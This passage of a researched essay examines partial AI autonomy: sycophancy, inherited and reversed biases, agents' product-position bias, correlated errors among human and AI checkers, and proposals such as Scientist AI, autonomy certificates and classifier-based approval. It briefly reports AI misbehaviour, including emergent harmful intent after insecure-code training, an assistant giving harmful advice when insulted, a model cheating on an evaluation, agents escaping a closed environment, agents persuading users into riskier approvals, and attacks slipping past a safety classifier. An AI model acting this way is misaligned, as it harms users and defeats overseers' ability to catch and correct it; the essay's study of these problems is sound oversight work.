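Developers can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. A document on the withdrawal, cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), also describes a training reward aimed at sycophancy. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' answers shifted when users hinted at one view or its opposite. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought the shift close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence.

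One fix may not work for every form of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three forms across 948 situations in which a user put social pressure on a model. A classifier that read only the model's answers identified the form 57.8% of the time, but the three forms were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. A developer who judged a correction by the model's answers could therefore remove one form and miss another.

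It is also unclear how well these measures match what bothers users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers call answers sycophantic without checking whether people see them that way.

### Prejudice in more than one direction

Some models reproduce familiar prejudices. Bini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen and colleagues that found strong racial bias when language models assessed mortgage applications. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions reduced the bias.

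Other models favor marginalized groups. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas involving characteristics such as those that discrimination law protects, in 50,400 trials. All nine had biases, which varied with the model and the dilemma, and the open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalized groups. Developers' efforts to prevent prejudice may have overcorrected, or the models may have learned a preference for the underdog from text. An auditor who looked only for prejudice against marginalized groups would miss this bias.

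A model can also have a prejudice that few auditors would think to test for. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on short stories about people with odd habits. The models picked up more habits from characters connected with prestigious universities, such as Yale or Cambridge, than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones.

### Human-like motives

In his "rite of passage" essay, Amodei claims that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from the text they learn from. He calls these motivations "personas" and thinks later training mostly selects among them. This is one reason he doubts that training inevitably makes models seek power. But he adds that a model could acquire a power-hungry personality from fiction, or learn from science fiction that AI systems are supposed to rebel.

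*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model has to represent what the people in a story or a forum argument want and believe in order to predict the text. Developers then train the model to play one character, the helpful assistant. If they reward behavior typical of a bad person, the assistant may become more like a bad person in general.

This would explain why a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training did not have this wider effect, presumably because writing it was no longer a sign of bad character. Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

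*Story Imprinting* tested whether human characters in training stories can change an assistant's behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. An assistant trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

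The researchers added these artificial stories after the model's main training. Their effect shows that an assistant can learn a response to provocation from human characters, and that a small number of examples can be enough. It does not show how much an assistant learns from ordinary novels.

Studies of models' internal activity also point to an early origin. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of activity that correspond to character traits, and found that patterns from early in a model's training on text could still strengthen those traits in the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models represent emotions about as clearly before assistant training as after it.

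None of this proves that a model wants anything. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that language models have no interests or social goals, and that "sycophancy" is misleading because a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage. A model that is not ambitious may still represent ambition well, because it has to predict ambitious people. For someone supervising an agent, this distinction matters less than whether the behavior is consistent, since an agent that imitates a spiteful employee can do the same damage as a real one.

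The persona account may also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model could have goals beyond those of the assistant character. They work for Amodei at Anthropic, so their agreement with him is not independent support. Some apparent motives come from stories about machines and are hardly human. When Anthropic's researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

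### When a biased system acts

A person can decline a biased suggestion from an AI system, but an agent with the same bias may act on it thousands of times before anyone looks at the pattern.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used a mock online shop to study how AI agents choose products. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to pick one for a typical shopper. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and labels to separate the effect of a product's position from the effect of its quality.

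A product's position strongly affected whether the models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored the top row, but different columns. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini.

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 made 10,000 purchases from a page of eight identical products. Without any position bias, each product would sell 1,250 times. Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply these sales instead:

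| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1,147 | 2,695 | 2,341 | 1,544 |
| Bottom row | 337 | 793 | 688 | 454 |

When the model acts as an agent, the seller in the bottom right corner loses about 800 sales. If the same model only made recommendations, and shoppers accepted 60% of them and otherwise chose evenly among the eight products, that seller would make 772 sales and lose about 480. The loss is smaller because shoppers ignore some of the advice. If they accepted every recommendation, the seller would lose about 800 sales, as it does with the agent.

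Asking shoppers to approve each purchase would not reveal the bias, because the products are identical and every purchase looks reasonable. The bias appears only when someone compares many purchases. Even then it might look like good judgment, since real shops often put their most popular products at the top. If the shop ranks products by sales, the first 10,000 purchases will also help decide which products get the best positions for the next 10,000.

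Shoppers can lose money when the products differ in price. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving an item from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, so the agent might be about as likely to buy a $40 item in the top row as the same item for $20 in the bottom row. For Gemini, the move offset a price increase of only about 17%.

Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller could therefore gain or lose many customers overnight without changing anything.

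The mock shop had only one page and no detailed product descriptions, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested. Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers. People also favor products near the top and respond to endorsements, so the agents may have inherited those tendencies. The models' preferences for different columns are harder to trace to people.

### Biases that shrink, reverse or have no human source

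Results from Lee and colleagues' larger models and from Bini and colleagues' questions about beliefs suggest that some inherited errors fade as models improve. Other errors reverse direction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested GPT-4o and o1-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering, on two dilemmas, with 1,000 requests for each. In one, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path.

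GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini 99.2%. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, whereas o1-mini did in 40.1% of replies. A weaker preference for inaction is not necessarily an improvement, since an agent willing to kill someone for the greater good would alarm many people. The title of Dentella and colleagues' article makes this point more generally.

Other biases may not come from people. Cheung and colleagues found no human equivalent of the models' preference for "no". *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recommend AI-related options disproportionately often and overestimate salaries in AI jobs compared with similar jobs outside AI. Models could still have inherited this bias from the large amount of enthusiastic text people have written about AI.

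Researchers can measure a model's biases more precisely than a person's. They can give a model the same loan application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's race, which they couldn't do with a loan officer. A developer who finds a bias can correct it for every user at once, but the same central control means that a bad update gives every user the same new bias.

### Whether inheritance is strongest in the middle

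AI systems acquire human biases from the text and ratings they are trained on, and this effect is probably strongest while they learn mostly from people. Chatbots already learned this way, so the effect predates partial autonomy. Partial autonomy matters because systems then act on these biases, often with no person able to reject the result.

Developers increasingly train models on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs with thorough tests. This training rewards correct answers whether or not people would have liked them. It should help most with errors of reasoning, which is consistent with Bini and colleagues' results on beliefs and preferences.

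Hiring, lending and moral advice usually have no agreed answer for software to check against. A company could create one from its past decisions, but that might bring the bias back. An agent rewarded for choosing the same applicants as the company's managers would learn the managers' prejudices along with their good judgment, and learning either would raise its score.

Training of this kind might also weaken the link between models and human motives. A commenter on *The persona selection model*, the LessWrong version of Marks and colleagues' essay, asks what will happen when such training uses more computing power than learning from text does. Models might then become less like human characters, which could remove some human vices but also make their behavior harder to predict, because people have much more experience with spite and ambition than with motives that arise from passing automatic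 tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's evaluation may be an early example, although its cause is unclear.

As with other errors, the harm from inherited bias will peak under partial autonomy only if the bias later shrinks faster than the number of actions grows. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, bias fell by at most a factor of about 4.5 within a model family, too little to offset a tenfold rise in actions. A targeted correction could reduce bias much more, as Bhalla and Gligorić's did for sycophancy, but developers can target only biases that someone has measured.

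## What happens when people and AI systems make the same mistakes

A company that does not know what biases its AI system has may add a second checker, either a person or another AI system, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. The second checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first checker's.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of errors, and their misses have a correlation of r. The share that gets past both is:

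share that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent (correlation r = 0), 1% of errors get past both. If r is 0.5, that rises to 5.5%. If r is 1, they always miss the same errors, so two checkers catch no more than one.

If two checkers each miss a share p of errors, and the correlation between their misses is r, the second misses a share p + r(1 − p) of the errors the first missed. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, this is 55%, so the second checker catches less than half of what got past the first. As checkers improve and p approaches zero, this share approaches r, so the value of adding another checker depends increasingly on the correlation.

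In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the human and the automatic classifier missed the same 110 dangerous commands, compared with about 100 expected if their misses had been independent.

Checkers can make the same mistakes without influencing each other. Suppose one error in six is hard to spot and gets past each checker half the time, while the others get past only 2% of the time. Each checker misses 10% of errors, but about 4.2% get past both, because the misses are concentrated on the hard cases. Software engineers have long known about this problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that human teams working independently made correlated mistakes, and Eckhardt and Lee modeled this as the result of some inputs being hard for everyone.

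Correlated errors also limit how much a large panel can add. If the errors of n judges correlate at r, averaging their answers is worth about as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. At that level, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more answers would not raise the total above 1.7.

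### How alike AI systems' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It uses results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
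| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because many multiple-choice questions have one especially tempting wrong answer that people would often choose too. The table shows that models' mistakes are alike, but not that they are more alike than people's. Some evidence for the stronger claim comes from a study of creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, which found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

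More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, the researchers' estimates imply that when both were wrong, two models of average accuracy gave the same answer 60% of the time, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate did so about 74% of the time. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy added about five points and a shared developer about seven. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

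Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that does not count two models as similar just because both are usually right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, based on the probability each gives to every option. Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two such models that are each right on 80% of five-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree 79% of the time, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4.

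Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, since models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

Faulty answer keys could explain some of the shared mistakes. If the key is wrong, two good models may both answer correctly but appear to share a mistake, and this will happen more often as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error* checked its own questions for this problem and flagged 5.5% of the keyed answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. This suggests that faulty keys had little effect on those estimates, but it does not show how much they affect results on multiple-choice tests.

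Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he gives as typical for human forecasters.

Part of that correlation comes from the unpredictability of the outcomes rather than from shared mistakes. Two forecasters who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will be off by the same amount on every toss, even though neither could have done better. All three models also overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a common bias.

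### When models judge one another

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another's work. A judge model that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognize the right answer to a question it gets wrong. A weak judge may therefore reject a stronger system's correct work as well as miss its errors.

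Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy could explain much of this, since good models tend to resemble good judges. Adjusting for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

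Goel and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that AI judges give a model generous marks because it is similar to them. Proving this would require a way to make a model less like its judge without making it worse. They also found that when they trained a larger model on a small model's answers, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike before training.

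A panel of AI judges from several providers may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement on a panel can reveal mistakes that only some judges make, but not those that all of them endorse. If a company sends a person only the cases on which its AI judges disagree, that person will never see the errors that all the judges share.

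The effects can spread beyond one company. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers with the same job description, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since 20 perfect recruiters would all choose the same quarter. But if one model underrates an applicant, the next is more likely to underrate them too.

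### Biases that pass back to people

AI systems acquire biases from people's text, ratings and tests, and people can then acquire those biases from AI systems. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

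Another 50 people then did the task with the network. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, a large effect of 0.84 standard deviations, and 61% of the time in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they were not simply copying it.

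The network seems to have exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a three-point lean toward "more sad", it reproduced that lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. The random answers contained no other pattern to learn, so always giving the more common answer was the best way to match them. This suggests that amplification could be worst where human judgment is least consistent.

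People who worked with other people's answers instead of the network's did not become noticeably more biased. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who worked with the network. Telling participants that the network was a person weakened its influence but did not remove it.

The same process can improve people's judgment. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased one shifted their estimates toward its bias. The two effects were about equally strong, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

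Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced White men 85% of the time. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no rise. The researchers repeated the dot and image experiments with similar results. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that biased recommendations could push people's decisions either toward gender stereotypes or away from them, and a larger repeat by the same team confirmed this.

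None of these experiments completed the loop by training a second AI system on data from the people who had become more biased. Glickman and Sharot also did not test whether the effect lasted.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied what happens after people stop using an AI. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave the right advice on most samples but was always wrong about one kind, with a 40% to 60% split. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI made more errors on these samples than those without it, by 0.59 standard deviations. In later experiments, the researchers switched the AI off partway through. The table shows error rates on the samples it had been wrong about.

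| Experiment | Participants | With the AI | After it was switched off | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 199 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third | 197 | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third | 243 | 35% | 24% | 6% |

People also applied the AI's bias to evenly split samples, which it had never advised them on. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.61 in the third.

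Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to protect people. In the 2023 experiments, 58% and 81% of those asked said they had noticed errors in its advice. Practicing without the AI did not help much either. Half of the participants in the third experiment began without it and got 7% of these samples wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once they had its advice.

The last row of the table comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a replication by the same researchers with nearly the same task. The 35% and 24% in that row are for people who used the AI without any warning. The researchers warned another group that AI can be biased before letting them use it, and this group made errors on 15% of the samples after the AI was off. That rate was not significantly different from either the 6% for people who received the same warning but never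 used the AI or the rate for unwarned users.

The participants were not doctors, and no patient depended on their answers. They also worked without AI directly after working with it, so the experiments do not show whether the bias would last until the next day. A similar effect may occur in real clinics. The 2026 paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

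Spiro looked for the effect among Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Their forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but also toward the truth. Once he adjusted for that, he found no clear influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so its result is weak evidence that there is no effect. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, which gave them less reason to copy.

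### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

Shared errors could make partial autonomy especially risky if today's systems make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. A manager with a common prejudice may see nothing wrong with an agent that has learned it. Later systems might make fewer of these mistakes but more that are unfamiliar, as developers rely less on human text and ratings.

There is some evidence that people and models share errors. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, the biases of human forecasters and models had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. ChatGPT could not have caused those human biases, so he concludes that the models inherited them. But five topics is a very small sample, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After the release the correlation was −0.28, which is hard to explain if the models had simply learned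 stable human biases. Goel and colleagues also mention earlier research in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

These studies show that people and AI systems make some of the same errors, but not that supervisors miss the shared ones more often. To test that, researchers would need to give supervisors both human-like and unfamiliar errors, equally serious, and compare how many of each they caught.

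*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people and models still fail in different ways. Small changes to an image can reliably fool an image classifier, but they affect people only under severe time pressure, and even then much less. A human reviewer might therefore catch errors that a second model would share. This argument is persuasive for altered images but less so for hiring decisions or moral advice, where models have learned from what people wrote.

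The idea that later systems will make unfamiliar errors is conjecture, and so is any claim about how well people would catch them. People would easily spot an absurd error, such as an agent ordering 4,000 eggs for a family of four, and their misses would have little correlation with the system's own. But an error in a long argument that nobody can follow might be almost impossible to find. People would miss nearly all errors of that kind, so a low correlation would not help.

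The evidence on AI judges suggests that shared errors may remain a problem beyond partial autonomy. In a hypothetical case, two AI checkers each improve from missing 10% of errors to missing 5%, but the correlation between their misses rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The share of errors that both miss then falls only from 5.5% to about 4%. It is uncertain whether real correlations will keep rising, because the evidence for the trend comes mainly from older models answering multiple-choice questions. If they do, replacing human supervisors with AI ones would remove the checkers whose mistakes are most likely to differ.

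People can pick up biases even from AI systems that have no autonomy. In all of these experiments, the AI gave advice or produced pictures but took no actions. Under partial autonomy, a supervisor who has picked up an agent's bias might also approve the actions that result from it, but these experiments did not test that. Even after people stop supervising a system, their biases can still affect it if developers keep training it on what people write and how they rate its answers.

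## Proposals for reducing the risk of the middle levels

A human supervisor makes an AI system safer only by catching its mistakes, and under partial autonomy many supervisors catch few of them. Some proposals would keep a supervisor permanently, while others would hold a system back until it can do without one. Others would require better evidence before each reduction in supervision, change supervisors' duties, or slow AI development to give everyone more time.

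### Staying below full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues expect risk to rise with autonomy and conclude that developers should never build fully autonomous agents. They recommend semi-autonomous systems that people can reliably override, along with new ways to verify that an agent cannot escape the limits people set. They would apply the same rule to artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

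Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, set a different limit. They would ban fully autonomous systems, which they define as those that can develop their own objectives and lack responsible human oversight. They also reject lifting the ban after some number of years, because some of their arguments would still apply. For example, AI systems learn prejudice and deception from human data, and people have not lost those traits over the generations.

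A ban on full autonomy could prevent the largest transfers of control, including some of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it would not address complacency. If risk peaks under partial autonomy, keeping systems there permanently could be the worst choice. Mitchell and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that the advantage of semi-autonomous systems depends on the kind of human involvement. Adewumi and colleagues leave developers to decide how to provide oversight in each field.

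Supporters of full autonomy object that people delay work that machines could do faster. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. That is a good reason to give people worthwhile jobs, but approving commands without reading them is not a worthwhile job.

### Building AI that predicts instead of acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding much of the danger by building a capable system that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. Scientists could use it for research, including research on building safer AI, and companies could use it as a guardrail to check their agents' proposed actions.

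*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, and the surrounding software could block the patch if the predicted risk was too high. In a more recent version of the design, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. Suppose releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The odds rise about tenfold, so a guardrail that allows only a fivefold increase would withhold the answer.

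*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep an AI predictor from acquiring goals. Its training data would record most human text as claims, such as "this author wrote that the drug works". The system would then estimate whether the drug works, as one possible explanation of why the author wrote that. This is meant to let the system learn from people without imitating their motives. Training would also never reward the system for what happens after somebody uses its predictions, so it would have no incentive to steer events.

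They then derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system anyway:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous systems among randomly initialized ones with about the same training score. C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous system would be at most one in 10,000. If C were a million, the limit would be 100%, which is uninformative. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a system would have to give many coordinated false reassurances to cause serious harm, and that C is small because training never rewards it for doing so.

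This argument concerns hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest errors and deliberate misuse, as well as the safety of agents that people build on top of the system. They specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but have no finished algorithm for it. Scientist AI might therefore address inherited motives and provide a checker that does not tire, but the argument does not establish how often that checker would be wrong.

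Yoshua Bengio, who leads the project, says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the checker must also be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A company might then have to pay for two of the most advanced systems instead of one.

The other difficulty is that people want agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting back the result. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi expects people to do this and to remove human supervisors who no longer contribute. Competition would then reward whoever grants AI the most autonomy.

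Bengio and colleagues reply that countries and companies may find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents. They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that others build despite the risks. The second reply is more convincing, because it does not require anyone to give up a useful product. But used this way, Scientist AI is a new way to supervise partial autonomy rather than an alternative to it.

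LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, received 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described Scientist AI as under construction.

### Skipping the supervised stage

A developer could instead refuse to release a system that needs a supervisor, as Waymo decided to do with its cars. People would use the system only as a tool until it was reliable enough to work alone. Customers would never have to watch a machine that almost always works, which would avoid complacency and the handover problem.

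Feng and colleagues think the risks of an agent without user involvement outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they suggest two situations in which such an agent might be justified. The first is when the developer can show that human intervention makes the results worse, for instance because the information is too complex for the user to understand. The second is when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

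Both conditions are harder to meet than they sound. Evidence that people make the average result worse does not rule out that they sometimes prevent a disaster. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an environment that was supposed to be closed, so a developer would have to test the barriers as well as the agent.

Proving that a system can work alone is also hard unless it has first worked under supervision. Even Waymo started with paid safety drivers. But a company can train its own testers, monitor their attention and limit how much the system does. In the invented example from the first section, the partly autonomous system caused 16 units of harm a day from 1,000 actions. If only company testers used it, for 100 actions a day, it would cause 1.6 units a day even if they supervised no better than customers.

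This approach suits a system with one well-defined job. A general-purpose agent has thousands of jobs, and might be ready to sort email unsupervised years before it is ready to negotiate a contract. A developer would have to block each task until the agent could do it unsupervised. That would be unpopular with users who want help now and are willing to check the results, and a competitor could offer them that help.

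The approach also makes poor evidence more dangerous. A supervisor may notice if a developer has wrongly concluded that an agent is reliable, but nobody has that job when the agent is unsupervised.

### Widening autonomy as evidence accumulates

A more gradual approach is to let an agent do more only after it has passed an outside test. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The process would work like this:

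1. The developer chooses a level and writes an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher.
2. It sends the case to an outside body, along with a working copy of the agent for private testing. The body could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.
3. The outside body runs its own tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case claims.
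4. If it does, the body issues a certificate, which other developers and other agents can read. If not, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
5. The developer applies again if it changes the agent's technical specifications or surroundings. A database tool, for example, creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. The body can review minor changes more quickly.

An autonomy case is modeled on a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. An autonomy case makes a narrower claim than a safety case. For example, it can show that an agent always asks before deleting a file, without showing that the person it asks will read the question.

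Feng and colleagues illustrate this limit with two agents, one that can earn money entirely on its own and one that needs a user's approval to do so. If the user approves with a single click, the two agents pose similar risks despite their different levels. Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, which would increase its autonomy in practice without changing its certificate.

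Certificates would help most with agents being given autonomy on poor evidence, because someone other than the developer or a busy user would examine that evidence. However, the proposal sets no standard of reliability for moving up a level. An outside body could add one, such as 300 consecutive tasks without a serious error, but it would have to check those tasks itself rather than rely on users' records.

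Developers could reasonably object that this is too slow, since they change models and tools often and each change could invalidate the certificate. Faster review of minor changes would help, but small changes are not always harmless. Gemini's shopping bias, for example, reversed after an update. A better compromise might be to run standard tests automatically after every update and repeat the full review only if the results change or the agent gains new powers.

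Products with adjustable autonomy pose a further problem for certification. A certificate for Claude Code as a whole would have to reflect its most autonomous mode, even for someone who always uses Manual mode. Certifying each mode separately would give users more information, but they could still switch modes with a keystroke.

### Changing what people supervise

Companies can also leave an agent's autonomy roughly as it is and redesign the supervision. They could ask people about the plan and let software review the individual commands, since people object to plans far more often than to single commands. People would then be interrupted less often and could usually answer the questions they were asked.

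Anthropic has gone furthest with the second part. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode's classifier never approves some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

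Developers can test and repair automatic reviewers, usually faster than human supervisors can improve. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some of the attacks its classifier missed. In two weeks, Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

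People still have to handle the difficult cases. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then faces the takeover problem that Bainbridge described. A short explanation of what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier blocked it would probably help more than more approval buttons.

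Redesigned supervision reduces complacency about routine actions but does not remove it, and the classifier may miss the same errors as its users. A company can check for these shared misses by planting dangerous commands and measuring how many get past both the classifier and the users.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used for hiring, lending and policing. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

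The law also requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But awareness may not be enough, since a warning about AI bias did not clearly protect people in Vicente and Matute's replication.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person adds less protection if both make the same mistakes, for instance because both have already seen the system's answer.

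A legal duty to keep a human supervisor could also lead companies to keep one who contributes almost nothing but can be blamed when something goes wrong. The best reply is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so having a supervisor present is not enough. Whether the requirement works will depend on how regulators test effectiveness. They could ask companies to show how many planted errors their supervisors catch, which would be much stronger evidence than a training certificate.

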